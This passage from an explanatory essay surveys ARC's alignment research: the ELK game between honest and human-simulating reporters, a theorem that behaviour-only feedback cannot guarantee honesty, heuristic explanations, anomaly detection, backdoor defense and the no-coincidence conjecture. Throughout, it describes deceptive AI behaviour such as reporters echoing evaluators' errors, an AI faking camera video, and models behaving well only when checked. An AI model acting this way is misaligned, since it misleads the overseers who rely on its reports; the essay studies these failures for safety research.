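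**Working with many predictors.** A direct translator works with only one predictor. To find the diamond it might compare variables 38 and 187, which would produce gibberish in a different predictor. A human simulator reads only the actions and the video, so it works with many predictors, and the builder penalises it for that. It can escape the penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers with any other. This is easy if the predictor has a short description, as a physics simulation might, since a few laws can govern a huge number of atoms. But ARC noted that the predictor also has to describe the initial state of the world, including everything it knows about human psychology, and that description can't be short. ARC doubted that this would make the penalty work, but didn't consider the question settled.

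The last penalty is for answers that are inconsistent across cases. In ARC's example, there is a 1% chance that the vault stops a robber and a 1% chance that tampering makes it look as if nothing happened. Let *X* be an innocent-looking pattern of memory use that in fact helps to corrupt the camera. Given *X*, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49%, while a person would still say 1%. The diamond therefore looks safe about half the time when *X* occurs, far more often than a person would expect. Because a person considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely, the human simulator divides those cases evenly between them. It reports each one 25% of the time and almost never reports both, although two independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a successful defence 1% of the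 time, which doesn't produce this pattern. People could notice the strange pattern and penalise it without understanding *X*.

A bad reporter could start with the human simulator's answers and adjust them until the suspicious patterns disappear. Making the right adjustments depends on identifying where human expectations are wrong, which would seem to require running the huge predictor many times. The breaker suggests that a model only about twice the size of the human one could catch the same errors with little compute. ARC called this argument "very far from watertight" and thought some consistency check might well give the direct translator a large advantage.

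### Why ARC did not call the problem impossible

By the end of the main discussion, the breaker had a counterexample to every proposal, but Christiano and his coauthors did not believe they had found a fundamental obstacle. They had first thought the core difficulty was finding any training loss that prefers the direct translator, but several of their ideas handled the simplest version of that problem. After that, they could no longer tell whether there was a fundamental difficulty or just many technical difficulties with particular approaches. If there was a fundamental one, they said, nobody had yet found a counterexample that captured it cleanly.

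ARC did not show that a single situation defeats every combination of the penalties. A predictor that simulates low-level physics comes closest, because it can be large enough to defeat the first two penalties and simple enough to defeat the penalty on working with many predictors. But the downstream counterexample needs a robber who acts in a certain order, and the consistency counterexample needs a convenient model of intermediate size.

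ARC also had ideas with no clear counterexample, mainly because they were still vague. The one it found most exciting was to look at why a reporter's answers are consistent. A direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's own model of the world is, while a human simulator's are consistent largely because it searches for consistent stories. If developers could trace the reason for the consistency, they could reject the kind that comes from such a search, but ARC could not yet define a "reason".

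### A theorem about feedback

In June 2026, Friedl, Ward, Rapoport, Everitt and Richens formalised the tie between the two reporters. They report that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect during training.

A causal influence diagram describes an agent's environment. Like a Bayes net, it has variables joined by arrows, but some variables are the agent's decisions and others are the reward it is trained to maximise. In one example, an AI reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so they can't directly reward correct answers about it, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

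There are two diagrams, one for the true environment and one for the agent's beliefs about it. Let *Y* be the variable in question, *o* what the agent observes, and P_A the probabilities in the agent's own diagram. The answer *y* is truthful if *Y* really equals *y*. It is honest if

P_A(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ P_A(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*) for every possible value *y*′.

An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess, and it can be wrong. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is false.

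Correct feedback does reward honesty. If an infallible video review checks every call, the referee does best by always giving the most likely answer. Friedl and colleagues prove a stronger result for capable agents, using an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt. That theorem covers agents whose reward stays within δ of the best possible however the environment's probabilities shift. In almost all environments of a certain kind, such an agent must have learned nearly the true diagram, with errors at most proportional to δ. If its observations are also enough to determine *Y*, it gives the true answer a probability of at least 1 − *k*δ for some constant *k*. Once *k*δ is below one half, the true answer is its best guess, so such an agent is honest exactly when it is truthful. The result requires that the best behaviour depends on the environment's probabilities and that the agent's answers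 affect only its reward.

But feedback has to come from an evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can predict, every agent that maximises its reward will repeat them, as the human simulator does with three bad labels. The main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. It relies on a definition of goal misgeneralisation in which an agent behaves optimally for the intended reward *U* in training, but in new conditions competently pursues some other goal *V* and scores very badly on *U*.

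The proof has four steps.

1. Let *U* reward the answer that is most likely to be true, and *V* reward the answer that matches the evaluator's verdict. Since the evaluator is never wrong in training, the same behaviour is optimal for both there.
2. Consider an agent that is optimal for *V* under all conditions. In training, it is also optimal for *U*.
3. Assume that the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are optimal in training, meaning that for all the developers know, it may produce any of them. Then it may produce this one.
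4. In new conditions where the evaluator would be wrong, this agent gives the evaluator's wrong answer even though it could work out the right one. It is dishonest, and its goal has misgeneralised.

Like the proofs Lynch surveyed, this one depends on two situations that look identical. No training feedback can distinguish an agent that pursues *U* from one that pursues *V*, so the theorem covers even strategies nobody has tried, which ARC's series of counterexamples could not do.

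The argument depends mostly on the third step. Gradient descent finds some networks more easily than others that do equally well in training, so it is probably not indifferent in the everyday sense. Because of the phrase "for all the developers know", the theorem limits what developers can guarantee but doesn't predict what training will produce. If somebody proved that gradient descent favours direct translators, the theorem would no longer apply, even if the feedback still depended only on behaviour. The summary about behaviour is therefore somewhat broader than the formal result.

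### Ways around the theorem

ARC's penalties are one way to break the indifference, because they favour some reporters over others that give the same answers in training. The theorem doesn't rule out these penalties or feedback based on a model's internals, which Friedl and colleagues list as future work. Christiano and colleagues had warned that inspecting the internals has its own version of the problem. A researcher might find a neuron that represents "a person thinks there is a diamond" and mistake it for one that represents the diamond. And when a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the internals, a reporter can invent the structure that researchers are looking for.

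The theorem also assumes that the agent and the developers share one set of variables, which removes the mapping problem that ARC considered central. The ambiguity between *U* and *V* remains even under this assumption. But a proof that assumes shared variables can't show whether people could find the right mapping when the variables differ, or even what an honest answer would be about something missing from the AI's model.

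The theorem also doesn't establish how likely a dishonest agent is. A strategy that produced an honest agent 99.9% of the time would be consistent with it. ARC said that in practice it would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and reject any action if even one of them reported tampering. If ten reporters each had an independent 50% chance of being honest, all ten would be dishonest about once in a thousand times. Reporters with similar training would probably fail together more often than that. ARC expected this approach to fail for large models that learn to do their own internal optimisation.

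Two training methods aim for this sort of practical success. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a model to adopt an honest persona that reveals what it knows. If a reviewer could have written the training data after seeing only the model's outputs, the model can most easily learn to simulate that reviewer. The designers therefore use an outside model that also sees the hidden instructions behind each response, one set biased and one not. This is close to ARC's idea of having the vault's operator label the data, and it has the same weakness in the worst case, since the model could learn to simulate a reviewer who has seen the instructions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality and tells it which standard applies. In deployment, developers ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. No ideal evaluator took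 part in training, so the method depends on the model extrapolating in the right direction.

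## How ARC has used the method since 2022

In December 2021, ARC expected to make significant progress on ELK by the end of 2022. It hoped to be closer to solving the problem by then, or at least to understand clearly what made it difficult. Either result would have counted as success under Christiano's method. In early 2022, ARC invited outsiders to play the builder by offering prizes for new ELK proposals. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but none of the proposals solved the problem. By the end of the year, ARC had a new plan, but no solution and no argument that a solution was impossible.

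### From honest answers to explanations

In late 2022, ARC tried to define a "reason", which the ELK report had not done. ARC started from the heuristic arguments that mathematicians use when they have no proof.

Twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, are a standard example. Near a large number *N*, about one number in ln *N* is prime. If we treat the primality of *n* and *n* + 2 as independent, about one *n* in (ln *N*)² starts a twin pair. That is one in 191 near a million, and the expected number of pairs grows without limit as we count higher. The independence assumption is wrong, since *n* + 2 is odd whenever *n* is, but we can adjust the estimate for this and keep the argument. ARC wanted a formal language for arguments of this kind, which presume independence until someone points out a connection.

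ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* sets out a plan with three steps.

1. Define an explanation formally, as a heuristic argument.
2. Find explanations for a model's important behaviours that are specific enough to be useful.
3. Check whether a particular instance of a behaviour happens because of a given explanation.

Suppose a model often predicts that a smiling face will appear on camera. It may be predicting how light will reflect off a person, or that someone will tamper with the camera. If developers had an explanation for the model's prediction in ordinary cases, they could flag any case the explanation didn't cover. This is called mechanistic anomaly detection. People don't need to be able to read the explanation, as long as a computer can use it.

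ARC had some intuition for why the first and third steps should be possible, and expected significant progress within six months. It had no simple story for the second step, and considered it the main technical risk.

ARC first argued for the second step by saying that an explanation might need no more parameters than the model it explains. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. If that many were enough to explain one of its behaviours, developers could search for the explanation while they trained the model. ARC then found a counterexample in the Game of Life. The rules fit in perhaps 200 bits, but the explanation for some regularity might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC repaired the argument by looking at gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. Gliders only affect the statistics of a grid if it is big enough for them to appear often by chance, so a search that uses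 as much computation as the simulation should come across them too. The revised conjecture is that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. This follows the pattern of the builder–breaker game, with a conjecture in place of a training method, though ARC doesn't present it as a round of the game.

A second, more basic conjecture is that an AI able to predict the consequences of good and bad actions can also tell them apart. An action is good here if the model predicts that it will keep people safe, and bad if the model predicts that it will make the sensors show safe people. ARC had mostly assumed that this conjecture was true. If no efficient procedure can tell the two apart, even perfect labels for arbitrarily complex situations would not be enough to train an honest reporter. In a sense, the model would not know that it was tampering, so there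 would be no knowledge to elicit. ARC had no strong argument for either conjecture in the worst case, and no compelling counterexample. It decided to work first on telling actions apart, because it thought an argument that this is feasible would probably carry over to explanations.

One of ARC's test problems was whether a test for probable primes could be turned mechanically into a probabilistic test for primes. Fermat's test, for example, uses the fact that if *n* is an odd prime, 2^(*n*−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. The number 561 also passes, although it equals 3 × 11 × 17. So numbers can pass for two different reasons, and the result alone doesn't show which. Mathematicians found a way to tell by checking intermediate steps of the calculation. For 561, one of these steps is 2^140, which leaves a remainder of 67, and the square of 67 leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were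 prime, only numbers with a remainder of 1 or −1 could have a square that leaves a remainder of 1, so 561 is not prime. Finding this check took human insight, and ARC wanted to know whether a general procedure could find such checks automatically, since tampering with a camera might be much harder to distinguish from protecting a person.

In this case, ARC says explicitly that it was looking for impossibility arguments as well as solutions. It planned to spend perhaps 30% of its research effort looking for algorithms that explain models automatically, or for arguments that no such algorithm can exist in general. If the conjectures turned out to be false, it would stop trying to detect every difference in mechanism and look for special features of the difference between good and bad actions. It would also count concrete cases where explanation seems intractable as a useful result. If a decisive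 solution to alignment were clearly impossible, ARC thought it should consider a major shift towards empirical work.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

All of this assumes that explanations exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, we would expect somebody to be able to explain why. ARC formulated a precise version of this idea for circuits in 2023, and Eric Neyman presented it in February 2025 in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

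A reversible circuit *C* takes 3*n* bits and returns 3*n* bits, and no two inputs give the same output. Let P(*C*) be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. There are 2^(2*n*) such inputs. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a 2^(−*n*) chance of producing such an output, so the chance that none of them does is about

(1 − 2^(−*n*))^(2^(2*n*)) ≈ e^(−2^*n*).

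For *n* = 10, we would expect 1,024 of these outputs, and the chance of getting none is about 10^(−445). Some circuits have the property anyway. A circuit that flips every bit has it, for an obvious reason. ARC conjectures that there is always a reason, and that a computer can check it. More exactly, there is a fast checking algorithm V, which reads a circuit and a string of advice π, such that:

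- for every *C* with property P, some reasonably short π makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

"Fast" and "reasonably short" both mean polynomial in the size of the circuit. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every claim of the form "no such input exists" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Most complexity theorists think that is false, and so does ARC. The 99% version lets V accept some circuits that lack the property, provided they are unusual in a relevant way. For instance, a circuit that leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the rest has the property with a probability of about 37%, so V has to accept it on that evidence.

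ARC reached this statement by discarding easier ones. It first tried a version about counting triangles in random graphs, but that version was true for an uninteresting reason. Another version, about circuits that always output 1, failed because V could run the circuit on a few random inputs and ignore the advice.

The conjecture appears to be still open as of December 2026. ARC expects that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by sheer luck. Refuting it by example would also be difficult, since anyone who could show that a particular circuit has the property would probably have found a reason for it. But Neyman pointed out in a discussion of the conjecture that a refutation could show that every V misses some circuit without exhibiting one. He also reported that in experiments with small circuits,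 the ones with the property had very obvious structure, though this is weak evidence because small circuits have little room for subtle structure. In March 2025, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* showed that, given a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself. Disproving any of these stronger versions would therefore disprove either the conjecture or the assumption.

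ARC says it would want to know if the conjecture were false, and that it might then lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. A proof would still leave the main risk in the 2022 plan, which was failing to find short explanations, because the conjecture is only about whether they exist.

### Competing with random samples

*Competing with sampling* describes a more measurable goal that ARC set itself in 2025. Suppose developers have a detector that can recognise a catastrophic output, and want to know how often a model will produce one. They could run the model on many random inputs and count, but this is impractical for very rare events. If the detector fires only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, the chance of a catastrophic output is 10^(−18), and estimating it by sampling takes about 10^18 runs.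 An algorithm that takes the three conditions into account can estimate the probability of each separately, using about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

Real networks won't have such simple structure. ARC's matching sampling principle therefore makes a more modest claim about all networks, which is that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling. Let M be a network with parameters θ that takes a context *c* and an input *x*. For each architecture there should be an estimator G, and for each θ an explanation π about as long as θ at most, such that for any level of precision ε

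average over *c* of (G's estimate − true mean over *x*)² ≤ ε² × average over *c* of the variance over *x*.

The right-hand side is the error expected from averaging 1/ε² random samples, and G is allowed only about as much time as it takes to run them. An earlier version had no context *c*, so π could satisfy the principle by writing down the answer. With a random context, π has to help with many questions at once.

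G also has to be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of this, but the idea is that G never assumes that unseen cases resemble the ones it has checked. Suppose there is a crude argument that a network's average output is 0, and the network then returns 1 on a hundred random inputs out of 2^*n* possible ones. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no structural explanation for the pattern has to answer 100/2^*n*. ARC wants this counterintuitive answer because a deceptive model may behave well on every input that anyone checks.

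Another version of the principle is about finding π. Every training algorithm should have an explaining algorithm that runs alongside it and takes at most a fixed multiple of the time. If the two took equally long, training would cost twice as much. ARC considers that increase small compared with avoiding catastrophe, though it is well above the factor of 1.01 that Christiano once used as an example of a cheap safety method.

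In pursuing the new goal, ARC found a mechanistic algorithm that competes with sampling at estimating how much of a space lies on the right side of many random boundaries at once. ARC then found one for simple layered networks with random weights. That algorithm starts with statistics of the inputs, such as means, variances and correlations among several variables, and works out approximately how each layer changes them. By June 2026 it outperformed sampling, and ARC has since launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve on its methods. But a random network hasn't learned anything, and it needs no explanation π. For trained networks, ARC reported only partial progress in 2025, on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

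### When the finished weights reveal nothing

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer describes an impossibility argument that shaped ARC's plan. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to achieve indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. Winer points out that if a model's weights could be scrambled this way, standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case.

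ARC had already used the same tool, obfuscation, to prove an impossibility result in its paper *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The paper studies a game in which an attacker changes a program's behaviour on one secret input and a defender has to recognise that input when it arrives. It proves that no efficient defender can do this for all circuits of reasonable size.

An argument like this applies to every efficient method that starts from the finished weights, including those nobody has invented. In response, ARC proposes to watch training instead and record each new piece of structure as it enters the network, before anything can hide it. Winer writes that ARC thinks this is necessary for probes (tools that read a model's internal state) to withstand an adversary. Christiano had hoped for this kind of benefit in 2021, when he argued that an impossibility argument would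 show which assumption to drop. But Winer doesn't connect the two, and ARC had planned to build explanations during training since 2022, when the reason it gave was the amount of computation required.

The move would also require developers to run ARC's method from the start of training, so the method couldn't be used on a model that someone else had already trained. ARC also doesn't yet know how to record structure in a useful form. Winer suggests a series of programs that would each generate the network, ranging from a very short, slow one to longer, faster ones. For AlphaZero, an AI that learned board games by playing against itself, the shortest program would contain little more than the rules and the learning algorithm. But he admits that ARC hasn't fully understood any non-trivial problem of this type, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

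### A former researcher's doubts

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its agenda. In 2025, with ARC's support, he wrote a series of posts about the obstacles, and ARC pointed readers to the series.

Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because "Obama" often follows "Barack" in its training data. The full explanation involves American history, and no analysis of the weights will produce it, so an explanation of the model has to start from some unexplained facts. But if one of those facts can be that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, the explanation will never reveal a model that is only pretending. Matolcsi didn't see how to decide which facts could be left unexplained.

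He also saw that finding explanations could take too much computation. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects them. An algorithm rewarded for good explanations might try to rediscover gravity. That could take far more computation than training the model did, and the algorithm might run out before it reached anything to do with deception. A third problem is that explanations can appeal to goals. We explain food on a shop's shelves by saying that competent employees want to put it there. If an explanation of the SmartVault can appeal to a competent AI that wants the camera to show a diamond, it will fit an AI that fakes the video just as well as one that guards the diamond.

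A 2026 reply from within ARC conceded that the first worry had been serious, because ARC used to think that some logical facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, might have to be accepted as given. ARC now aims to explain everything inside a purely computational system. If losing its queen makes a model 96.2% less likely to beat a certain opponent, ARC should be able to derive that figure without playing the games. It would take only facts about the outside data as given, preferably simple ones. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. The reply also dropped the idea of dividing a budget between things to explain. The explanation should describe whatever structure training has put into the model, and the estimator deals with unstructured details by running for longer.

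This answers Matolcsi's question about where to draw the line better than ARC could in 2025, but it makes the task larger, as the reply acknowledges. ARC now has to explain all of a network's learned structure, and so far it has done this only for networks with little or no learned structure. The part about outside data is also mostly untested. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on it, though he thinks it has become a series of definite technical questions.

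Winer is most pessimistic about mechanistic anomaly detection, the third step of the 2022 plan. He writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, that he can't begin to say how it would work, and that he doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but the work is mostly on hold. In 2022 ARC expected this step to be easier than finding explanations. Without a conjecture, nobody can prove the step impossible either, because there is no exact claim to refute. ARC can continue without this step for now because estimating the probability of a catastrophe doesn't require it, but ARC would then need a detector that a cleverer model can't fool.

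### Christiano's return

Christiano left ARC to lead AI safety work in the US government and returned as executive director in 2026. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published that November, Patel (2026) introduces him as ARC's head and a new member of OpenAI's board. Christiano estimated a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and called ARC's approach the most promising single backup.

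He describes the agenda as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining what a neural network does is not much harder than training it to do it, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. ARC singled out this same step as the main risk in 2022. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, to do so for models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't answer. Matolcsi recalled that people at ARC usually gave its ambitious plans a 10–20% chance. Christiano's 25–50% estimate from 2021 is not directly comparable, because it had no deadline and covered any method without a known failure story.

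Christiano also thinks the bet is now specific enough to be wrong, so if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6–12 months. He doesn't say that ARC would then have an impossibility argument. It might learn only that its own estimators do worse than sampling on trained networks. To show that every mechanistic estimator must do worse, ARC would first have to define "mechanistic".
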